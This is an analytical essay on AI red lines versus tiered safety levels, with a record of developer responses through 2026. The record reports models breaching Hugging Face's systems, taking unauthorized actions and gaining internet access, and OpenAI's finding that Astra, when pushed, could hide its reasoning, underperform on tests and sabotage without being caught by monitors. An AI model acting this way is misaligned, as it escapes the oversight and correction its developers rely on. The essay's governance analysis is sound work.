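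The same property makes the line brittle. Schelling thought that the main inhibition against using nuclear weapons might disappear after their first use in a limited war. Rivals could also weaken the line without crossing it, for example by using nuclear explosions to move earth, which would make the weapons seem ordinary.

Schelling's limits do not have to be fair or sensible. The 38th parallel is only a line of latitude, but it became a natural place for the two sides in the Korean War to stop. A red line for AI could therefore coordinate rivals even if it did not mark exactly where the danger begins. But the rivals would have to notice when someone crossed it, and an AI developer can discover a forbidden ability in private. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 prohibits an entire class of weapons, yet the Soviet Union ran a large secret program for years after joining.

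### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

A limit also has to be worth keeping for each party separately. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied this with 400 students in Germany, divided into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for a common pool at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

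Twenty groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per member, and 18 of them reached it. Knowing the exact size of the loss made no significant difference. The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, and none of them avoided the loss. They proposed higher targets than the first 20 groups, about 167 chips on average compared with 150, but contributed only about half as much.

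The students had good reason to hold back. When the threshold is known, the chip that completes the total saves its buyer €15. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20 on a chip that costs €1 and so loses €0.80, even though the group as a whole gains €2 from it.

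Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range, again using groups of ten, with 500 students in all. They calculated that full cooperation would be in each player's interest only if the range was narrower than about 16 chips.

| Possible threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
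|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 figures exactly, so the two papers probably report the same groups there. The middle rows are new evidence, and they show that a little uncertainty is enough to make cooperation fail.

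Better information may help only partly if it arrives late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups began with a very wide range of possible thresholds and learned halfway through that the range was narrower. A warning that put the threshold within 10 percent of its expected value increased cooperation and made the loss less likely, but not reliably. A warning that put it within 30 percent did not.

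In the AI version of this game, companies contribute restraint instead of chips. A company that delays a model bears the cost, while everyone shares the reduction in risk. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe, and estimates differ by far more than 10 percent, so the experiments suggest that fear of catastrophe will not be enough to make companies hold back.

Announcing a red line would not be enough either. The students with the widest range could propose any target, and they knew that 200 chips would certainly be enough. Only about a third proposed 200, and hardly any group came close to contributing that many. Missing the proposed target carried no penalty of its own.

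A penalty could change this. If everyone else buys all twenty chips, a player gains an average of €8 by buying only the ten cheap ones. A fine of more than €8 for buying fewer than twenty would therefore make cheating unprofitable, even if nobody ever learned the true threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. Their work supports a clear line much more strongly when a penalty is attached.

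The experiments did not compare a red line with a ladder, but Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier study in which groups also had to reach an intermediate threshold halfway through the game. This modestly improved their chances of meeting the final threshold, which is weak evidence for having steps. All these games also leave out competition. A student who contributed less than the others gained only the money saved, while an AI company that ignores a limit may win the market.

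### What the main proposals would forbid

The IDAIS statement, which a group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024, sets out five red lines and describes the list as incomplete.

| Subject | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | Wording open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | "improve" |
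| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" |
| Cyberattack | Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | "serious" |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines | "consistently" |

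Only the ban on self-copying is much like "no gas". The other red lines require someone to judge an amount, and Schelling thought rivals could not settle that kind of question tacitly. A developer whose model helps weapons designers a little can argue that the help is not substantial, as it could under one of the company frameworks.

The Beijing statement is stronger on penalties. It would give a country access to global markets only if an international audit found that its AI rules met the agreed standard. An earlier statement from the same series of meetings, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, called for red lines that would require immediately terminating a system and all its copies.

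Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organized the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which appeared in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor.

The Global Call does not say what the red lines should be. Its organizers give examples but leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern uses of AI, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others concern the systems themselves, such as those that can replicate without human authorization or that people can't immediately shut down if they lose control of them.

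Some of these examples are weaker than the Beijing lines. The one on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit only deployment, so a company could develop such a model and keep it. The organizers define red lines as things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", yet they also cite OpenAI's halt at its Critical level, which is conditional.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, comes closest to a single red line. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. A company could not end the prohibition by adding safeguards, because it would have to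 persuade scientists and the public.

"No superintelligence" is as easy to remember as "no gas" but much harder to apply. Capability rises by degrees, and a developer cannot be sure beforehand which training run will produce a system that outperforms everyone. A regulator would need a limit that is easier to measure, set at a lower level of capability, and rivals could argue about that limit.

### What governments had done by December 2026

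Governments do not appear to have agreed on a general set of red lines by early December 2026, less than a month before the Global Call's deadline. The Call's organizers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, would produce a document listing clear and verifiable lines. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported a call for inclusive and collaborative governance but no such list. Xinhua says the next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

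Some officials have supported the idea. Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing in 2024 were enthusiastic about their statement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects later remarks by Chinese officials, including one that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries to agree on international red lines, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

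The United States has taken the opposite position. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he called "super intelligence". Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) also quotes his promise to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". A red line would not coordinate the most important rivals if the country with the leading developers rejects it.

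UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something closer to graduated safety levels. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, he called for common baselines for frontier AI, shared methods of evaluating risks, and the safeguards those risks required. He reserved firmer limits for military uses, including that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. His timetable, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), would run almost a year past the Global Call's deadline.

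The United States and China had already agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This fits Schelling's argument well, because the limit is simple and has no degrees. But both governments probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither was eager to hand over that decision. An agreement to give up a profitable or militarily useful ability would be a much harder test.

Experts also find it easier to agree on which areas need red lines than on where to draw them. Seventy-six experts from sixteen countries attended the Athens Roundtable, a 2025 meeting in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas in which participants raised possible red lines, from loss of control to human rights, but participants did not fully agree on the specific lines. Without that agreement, a developer may know that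 cyberattack deserves a red line but not where to stop.

### What experts thought of red lines

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about several kinds of limit. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part between September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards, while a capability threshold takes safeguards into account.

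Participants supported red lines, but no more than some of the alternatives. The statement that there should be red lines scored 1.01 on average, compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds and 1.07 for thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm. Thresholds based on computing power scored only 0.28. Participants also supported multiple tiers of capability thresholds, which scored 0.90.

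The ratings differed more on what should happen next. Participants gave 1.27 to pausing development and deployment when a system crosses a red line, and 0.83 to pausing at a capability threshold when the company lacks adequate safeguards. Experts therefore seemed to want both designs, with a firmer response for red lines.

The survey had no question about which design participants would choose if they could have only one, so it cannot show that preference. It also had no question about whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and some participants doubted that they were. A parallel public consultation with six open questions attracted 45 participants, three of whom also took the survey. Consultation participants wrote mostly about thresholds for computing power, and three of the 45 named self-replication as a possible red line.

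### Drawing the line too early or too late

Someone who sets a red line early has to guess which abilities will turn out to be dangerous. If the guess is wrong, the line may prohibit something useful and harmless while a more serious danger develops elsewhere. The natural remedy is to revise the line, and the experts in the survey strongly favored "future-proof" thresholds (1.47), which in the study meant frequently updated ones. But a red line works as a coordination point partly because it stays fixed. If governments move it every year, a company about to cross it has good reason to ask for another revision.

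If governments wait too long to adopt a red line, companies may cross it first. In March 2024, the Beijing statement ruled out AI systems capable of serious autonomous cyberattacks. No government enforced that line, and two and a half years later OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack. A model at that level can probably do what the statement said no system should be able to do. A government that adopted the same line now would have to order companies to give up a capability they already have, which is harder than stopping them from developing it.

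*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a safety buffer into the red line. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide how wide the buffer should be, which is again a question of degree. The students in the experiments faced the same choice, and most did not propose the safe end of the range.

### Who would declare a crossing?

People are also reluctant to apply a rule that ends a project. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official thinks wrongly stopping a model would do a quarter as much harm as missing a real crossing. The official should then stop the model once the chance of a crossing is above 20 percent. But an official who fears being blamed equally for either mistake would wait until the chance is above 50 percent. A red line with stopping as its only response also rules out a short delay for more tests. Such a delay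 might do only a twentieth as much harm as a missed crossing, so it would be worth ordering at a chance of about 5 percent if it allowed the official to prevent the harm.

Companies have an even stronger reason to hesitate. Anthropic cited a similar incentive when it rewrote its policy, because reaching a higher threshold could have led to a pause. Survey participants largely agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay below them (1.44).

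Supporters can partly answer this by placing the burden of proof on developers, who would have to satisfy their national authorities under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. An official would then only need to find the developer's evidence insufficient, which is easier than declaring that the line has been crossed when the evidence is doubtful. But officials and developers could then argue over how much evidence is enough, and a lenient official could set that standard very low.

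### Danger short of the line

A red line sets no requirements for a model that falls just short of it. A ban on mass-casualty weapons advice, for example, does not apply to a model that could help someone kill twenty people. The ban also does not require a company to improve its security as its models approach the line, although a thief could steal the weights and train the model further. If companies treat everything below the line as permitted, considerable danger can remain despite the strict rule.

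*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes tracking "precursory capabilities", the component abilities that a model needs before it can do something highly dangerous. Standards bodies would draw up a common list to replace companies' own loosely worded thresholds. A regulator could use the list to see that a model was approaching a red line. But this warning would be useful only if the regulator or the company then had to act, for example by testing more often or protecting the weights better, and those duties would amount to graduated safety levels below the red line.

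## What have developers done on reaching a level?

Developers that reached a level have mostly strengthened their safeguards and carried on. By early December 2026, none had publicly abandoned a model because it crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI came closest to stopping in August 2026, when it suspended part of the work on its Astra model, but it released Astra four weeks after first suspecting that the model had reached the top level. Several other pauses that year followed security incidents rather than capability test results.

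### Safeguards that were ready in time

In spring 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy or store a model if the model was far enough from every threshold for the ASL-2 safeguards to be adequate, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic had to reduce the risk in the meantime.

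On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established this. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic announced no pause and had little need for one, because it had been preparing for months. In October 2024, it had described four planned layers of protection against misuse: vetting for users who needed looser limits, filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a procedure for finding and patching new ways around the safeguards.

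Anthropic also made the level's security requirements slightly easier to meet. Eight days before the release, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that weapons risk came mainly from many people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is reasonable, but because the change came so close to the deadline, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic made it for that reason or in order to meet the deadline.

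By September 2026, Anthropic was no longer in doubt about weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic released the model to the public as Fable, with strict filters, and to vetted organizations as Mythos, with looser ones. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the next threshold, for novel weapons. Graduated safety levels are supposed to work this way, but only if the filters are on, and for the first eleven months of ASL-3, Anthropic's filters were off for some contractors' conversations.

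OpenAI's first High model followed the same course. A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Such a model needs stronger security, and OpenAI must add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, OpenAI published its preparations, which it later described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, and did not announce a halt.

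Google DeepMind has reported that some models triggered early-warning alerts, which are set below its Critical Capability Levels. In 2025 it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the cyberattack alert but not reached the level. The company expected that a later version might reach it within months, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. That August it reported a similar alert for weapons-related knowledge in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and released the model with extra precautions; neither alert required a halt.

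### The first High model in cybersecurity

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that day as the company's first model rated High in cybersecurity. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* describes the accompanying measures, including a trial of special access for trusted security professionals.

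The requirements were broader than in biology. Besides security and safeguards against misuse, OpenAI required protection against the model's own misbehavior before using it internally on a large scale. According to the framework, a model that could both attack computers and work alone for long periods might escape the restrictions on its activity, and the company could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

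OpenAI strengthened the safeguards with each later release, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also rated High. Then Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and found that they would probably have prevented the breach. The company had monitored its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, but not all the research in which models used tools. Its response to the High rating had therefore covered customers' use of the models better than the risk its own tests posed to outsiders.

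### A threshold that Anthropic ruled out

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic publicly ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a disputed threshold, the lower of the company's two for AI research. None of the other cases includes such a ruling.

Whether the model had crossed the threshold mattered less than one might expect. A crossing would have required Anthropic to write its affirmative case on misalignment, but not to stop training, and the sabotage report it published the same day covered much of the same material.

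### Astra reaches the top of OpenAI's scale

Astra was the first test of what OpenAI would do at its Critical level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

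On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra. The next day it announced this publicly and began to isolate test environments further, strengthen protection of the weights and restrict network access. It paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework actually requires a halt.

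Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some of Astra's training and evaluation already met the new requirements. A significant number of other workloads remained on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, intended for future versions of Astra, while it trained and tested on a smaller scale.

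OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement. When it confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Under the new controls, automated monitors examined everything Astra did with tools, along with its written reasoning. If they found a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alerted staff, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within thirty minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

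### Was there a Critical standard?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a specific standard for safeguards at the Critical level. Its 1 September announcement sets out two aims for the safeguards "required for critical capabilities". They must robustly prevent malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI then described the measures in place and said it believed they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same phrase its framework uses for High. It did not say how often a safeguard may fail at Critical, or how the requirement differs from the one for High.

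The framework requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but not to publish them, so the company could argue that its internal requirements were the missing standard. It could also argue that the duty to halt began only with the formal finding of 1 September, which would mean that the halt required at the highest level lasted no time, because the new safeguards were already in place.

It is at least as natural to read the halt as applying from 6 August, when OpenAI had reason to suspect that Astra was a Critical model, because Astra did not become more dangerous when the assessment finished. If the halt lasted from then until OpenAI had specified the safeguards, the Astra training that continued in August was permissible only if OpenAI specified them almost immediately. On 18 August, OpenAI described its stronger security requirements as still partly under construction. OpenAI slowed development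 substantially, but there is no public evidence that it ever halted Astra's development altogether.

### What OpenAI released

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would not give a date for the model's general release. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through the Daybreak Blue program. Ordinary users got a version with more filters, which OpenAI warned might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

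OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, if refusals were the only protection and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about eight tries. OpenAI therefore also relied on other safeguards, including filters outside the model and restrictions on suspicious accounts.

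Astra also behaved better in tests modeled on the Hugging Face breach. Researchers gave the models extremely hard tasks and left nearby security systems as bait. Sol, tested without the safeguards used in public products, went for the bait in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none.

The monitoring results were less reassuring. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. OpenAI had seen little sign that Astra would do this unprompted. Still, the release depended partly on monitors that read the model's reasoning, and assigning any model to a level depends on the model not hiding what it can do.

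### Stops that followed incidents

OpenAI's other pauses in 2026 came after something went wrong. Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some training for Astra.

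OpenAI cited both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down in August, and the hold on its largest run was a response to both. But Astra played no part in the breach. The two-week pause was a response to the breach, while the extra restrictions on Astra after 7 August came from the capability finding.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model involved in the breach. This is the closest thing in the public record to a permanent stop for a particular model. OpenAI deactivated it because of what it had done, and no capability threshold required the deactivation.

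Anthropic also paused some training that summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. The models had been operating without their normal cybersecurity safeguards as part of a test. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave its pretraining researchers security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. This was a conditional halt with stated terms for ending it, although the company's tiered policy had not called for it.

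After Astra's release, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. This was OpenAI's broadest stop, covering more of its work than the restrictions on Astra had. It resumed frontier training without live internet access, as it later described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. An actual escape is harder to dispute than a test score, and OpenAI did not have to decide which level the model belonged to before acting.

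### Anthropic finds its research threshold met

After the February rewrite, Anthropic had one threshold for automated AI research, with two ways to meet it. The first was a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The second was an observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration.

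In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second test requires overall progress to speed up. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the old pace, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the pace compared with a world without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define precisely.

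On 1 September, Anthropic still described its newest model's effect on research as in line with current trends. Ten weeks later, it declared the threshold met in the prospectus for its sale of shares. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares the successive drafts. The first, dated 26 October, warned that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November, the company added that this had happened in the past and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. The declaration appeared in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed on 10 November. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

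Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The finding therefore does not contradict the company's earlier assessment of Claude Fable 5.2. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), it said that the underlying model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

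Forecasts let a developer act earlier than benchmarks do, because by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is already done. But outsiders can't check the forecasts. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from reporting some of the forecasts METR had seen. The earlier evidence was close to the threshold of 2. By METR's calculation, figures in Anthropic's private August report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

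### Did the policy require the November delay?

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down. News reports differed on what the slowdown covered. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, specified that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. A company that has only delayed training can still release a model it has already trained. The training delay has more support, and it would push back the next model's release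 even without a general pause on releases.

The policy did not require the delay. At the research threshold, Anthropic's plan for itself consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports with outside review. The plan does not include a halt. The policy does commit Anthropic to delays in two situations involving a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are as good.

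Anthropic does not appear to have said that either situation applied. Amodei (2026) called the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Since April, the policy has also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause when no commitment requires it to.

Anthropic's earlier policy, which included the commitment to pause that Williams and Freund describe, would probably have required more, because its upper research threshold was much like the one Anthropic met in November. Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped the commitment, one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model unilaterally, but on terms it set itself.

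According to Amodei, no incident caused the delay either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the delay was meant to improve alignment and tighten security around the weights, and that Anthropic could extend it in January if progress was too slow. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others. It also adopted a trial rule that it will not use a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities for the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this period absurdly short. The delay came twenty days after the threshold finding, so the two may be connected, but neither Nolan nor Ortutay reported that one led to the other.

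### How much the record can show

The record covers only a few cases at three companies, and nearly all the information comes from those companies. They ran the tests, decided when the evidence was strong enough and chose what to publish. A crossing that a company missed or did not disclose would not appear in the record. Outside checks are also limited. METR based its conclusions about Claude Mythos 5.2 on access to the model and information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

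The length of a pause is also limited evidence of how much the company gave up. Stopping some kinds of training for "several weeks" could be a serious sacrifice, or the company could fill the time with other work. Without the original schedules, outsiders can't tell how much a pause delayed a model. The table separates stops that followed a finding about capabilities from those that followed an incident.

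| Case | Trigger | What the policy required | What stopped, and for how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Level not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards before release | No announced stop | Release under ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Level assumed as a precaution | High safeguards before release | No announced stop | Release with the safeguards |
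| Google DeepMind, two Gemini 2.5 models, 2025 | Early warning below a level | Investigation and a prepared response | No announced stop | More testing and precautions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | High safeguards before release and large-scale internal use | No announced stop | Release, with special access for trusted users |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Level ruled out | A written case on misalignment, if crossed | Nothing | Sabotage report; threshold removed two weeks later |
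| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach, summer 2026 | Incident | No threshold involved | Reinforcement learning on the latest models, two weeks | Tighter isolation; one model deactivated |
| Anthropic, unauthorized actions, summer 2026 | Incident | No threshold involved | Some training of unreleased models, several weeks | Staff moved to security work until they met exit criteria |
| OpenAI, Astra, August 2026 | Critical not ruled out, then confirmed | A halt until OpenAI specified Critical safeguards | Work below the new security requirements; largest run held until 28 August | Release on 3 September with restricted cyber access |
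| OpenAI, research model online, September 2026 | Incident | No threshold involved | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, eleven days | Frontier training without live internet access |
| Anthropic, research threshold, 10 November 2026 | Level met, based on forecasts | The company's own safety plan, with no halt | No stop announced with the finding | A promise of further reports |
| Anthropic, next model, 30 November 2026 | Neither, according to Amodei | Nothing | Training, for at least six weeks | Possible extension in January |

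## Do safety levels turn stopping points into upgrade points?

Most developers that reached a safety level added safeguards and continued. One explanation is that graduated levels encourage this because, with a next level already defined, staff treat reaching a level as a set of tasks to complete, and nobody has to ask whether the company should continue. Anthropic described its levels similarly in May 2025, when it defined a capability threshold as a "trigger for shifting" from one set of safeguards to the next.

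In one sense they do by definition, since a ladder is a set of rules for continuing with better safeguards. The causal claim is the one worth testing. Suppose two companies with the same rivals and the same threshold have each built Alder, the invented model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. One company's policy lists the safeguards for the next level, while the other's has no such list and requires it to stop and decide afresh whether to continue. If the causal claim is right, the company with the list will resume sooner, sometimes with a residual risk that the other would have refused. If both resume on the same day with the same protections, the ladder made no difference.

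Nobody has made that comparison, and nearly all the published frameworks are ladders of some kind, so the evidence is indirect.

### Two posts from October 2023

The argument began a month after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), when campaigners were calling for a pause in AI development. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended RSPs in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies and governments to adopt that condition. A company would stop scaling when a model reached a stated capability and start again once it met stated targets for safety and security.

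For models that might be able to seize control from humans, Hubinger wanted the final condition to be evidence that developers understood what was happening inside the model. Nobody knew how to provide such evidence, so he wanted policies to leave an explicit gap for researchers to fill later. If they had not filled it in time, the company would be unable to continue scaling and would have to move resources to studying how its models worked internally. His upgrade point was therefore also a stopping point, and the stop could be long. He even thought the best way to achieve a complete stop was a policy of this kind with conditions that were practically impossible to meet.

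Hubinger expected companies to accept strict conditions on future models because people give up future value more readily than present value. But the future value eventually becomes present value, and a company can withdraw a promise it made unilaterally. His plan dealt with this by having governments turn the promises into law.

Siméon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, objected that the name "responsible scaling" implied a company would scale whatever its safety tests found. He gave ASL-3 as an example. Anthropic had already described the safeguards that would be enough for a model able to help with biological weapons, while it was still working out how large the risk from such a model would be. Campos asked whether any risk estimate would be high enough to make the company discard those safeguards and stop for two years.

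He proposed first setting a tolerable probability and severity of harm, then requiring the developer to show that its risk was below that limit. Because developers could measure capabilities so poorly, some forecasters and safety researchers he consulted put the yearly chance of an ASL-3 system causing human extinction above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent. He objected that Anthropic had offered no estimate of its own. His sample was informal, and eighteen months of ASL-3 models without a catastrophe is too short a period to test these estimates.

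Campos also attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company race ahead because it considers itself safer than its rivals. He noted that Anthropic had adopted only a weak version, but he thought any such clause would destroy the commitment because every developer believes it has a good reason to be at the frontier.

Both men wanted governments to act but disagreed about whether company policies would help. Hubinger saw them as a first draft of regulation, while Campos expected companies to promote a weak version that policymakers could not tell from a strong one. In early 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post concluded that voluntary policies were unlikely to make companies pause until they were reasonably safe, though policies enforced through regulation might.

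### The pause in Anthropic's old policy

Anthropic's policy did contain what Hubinger described. In the first version, Anthropic wrote that following its levels "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic described the pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy. In its public announcement, however, it emphasized the pause as an incentive to solve safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling", which is close to the attitude that critics attribute to ladders.

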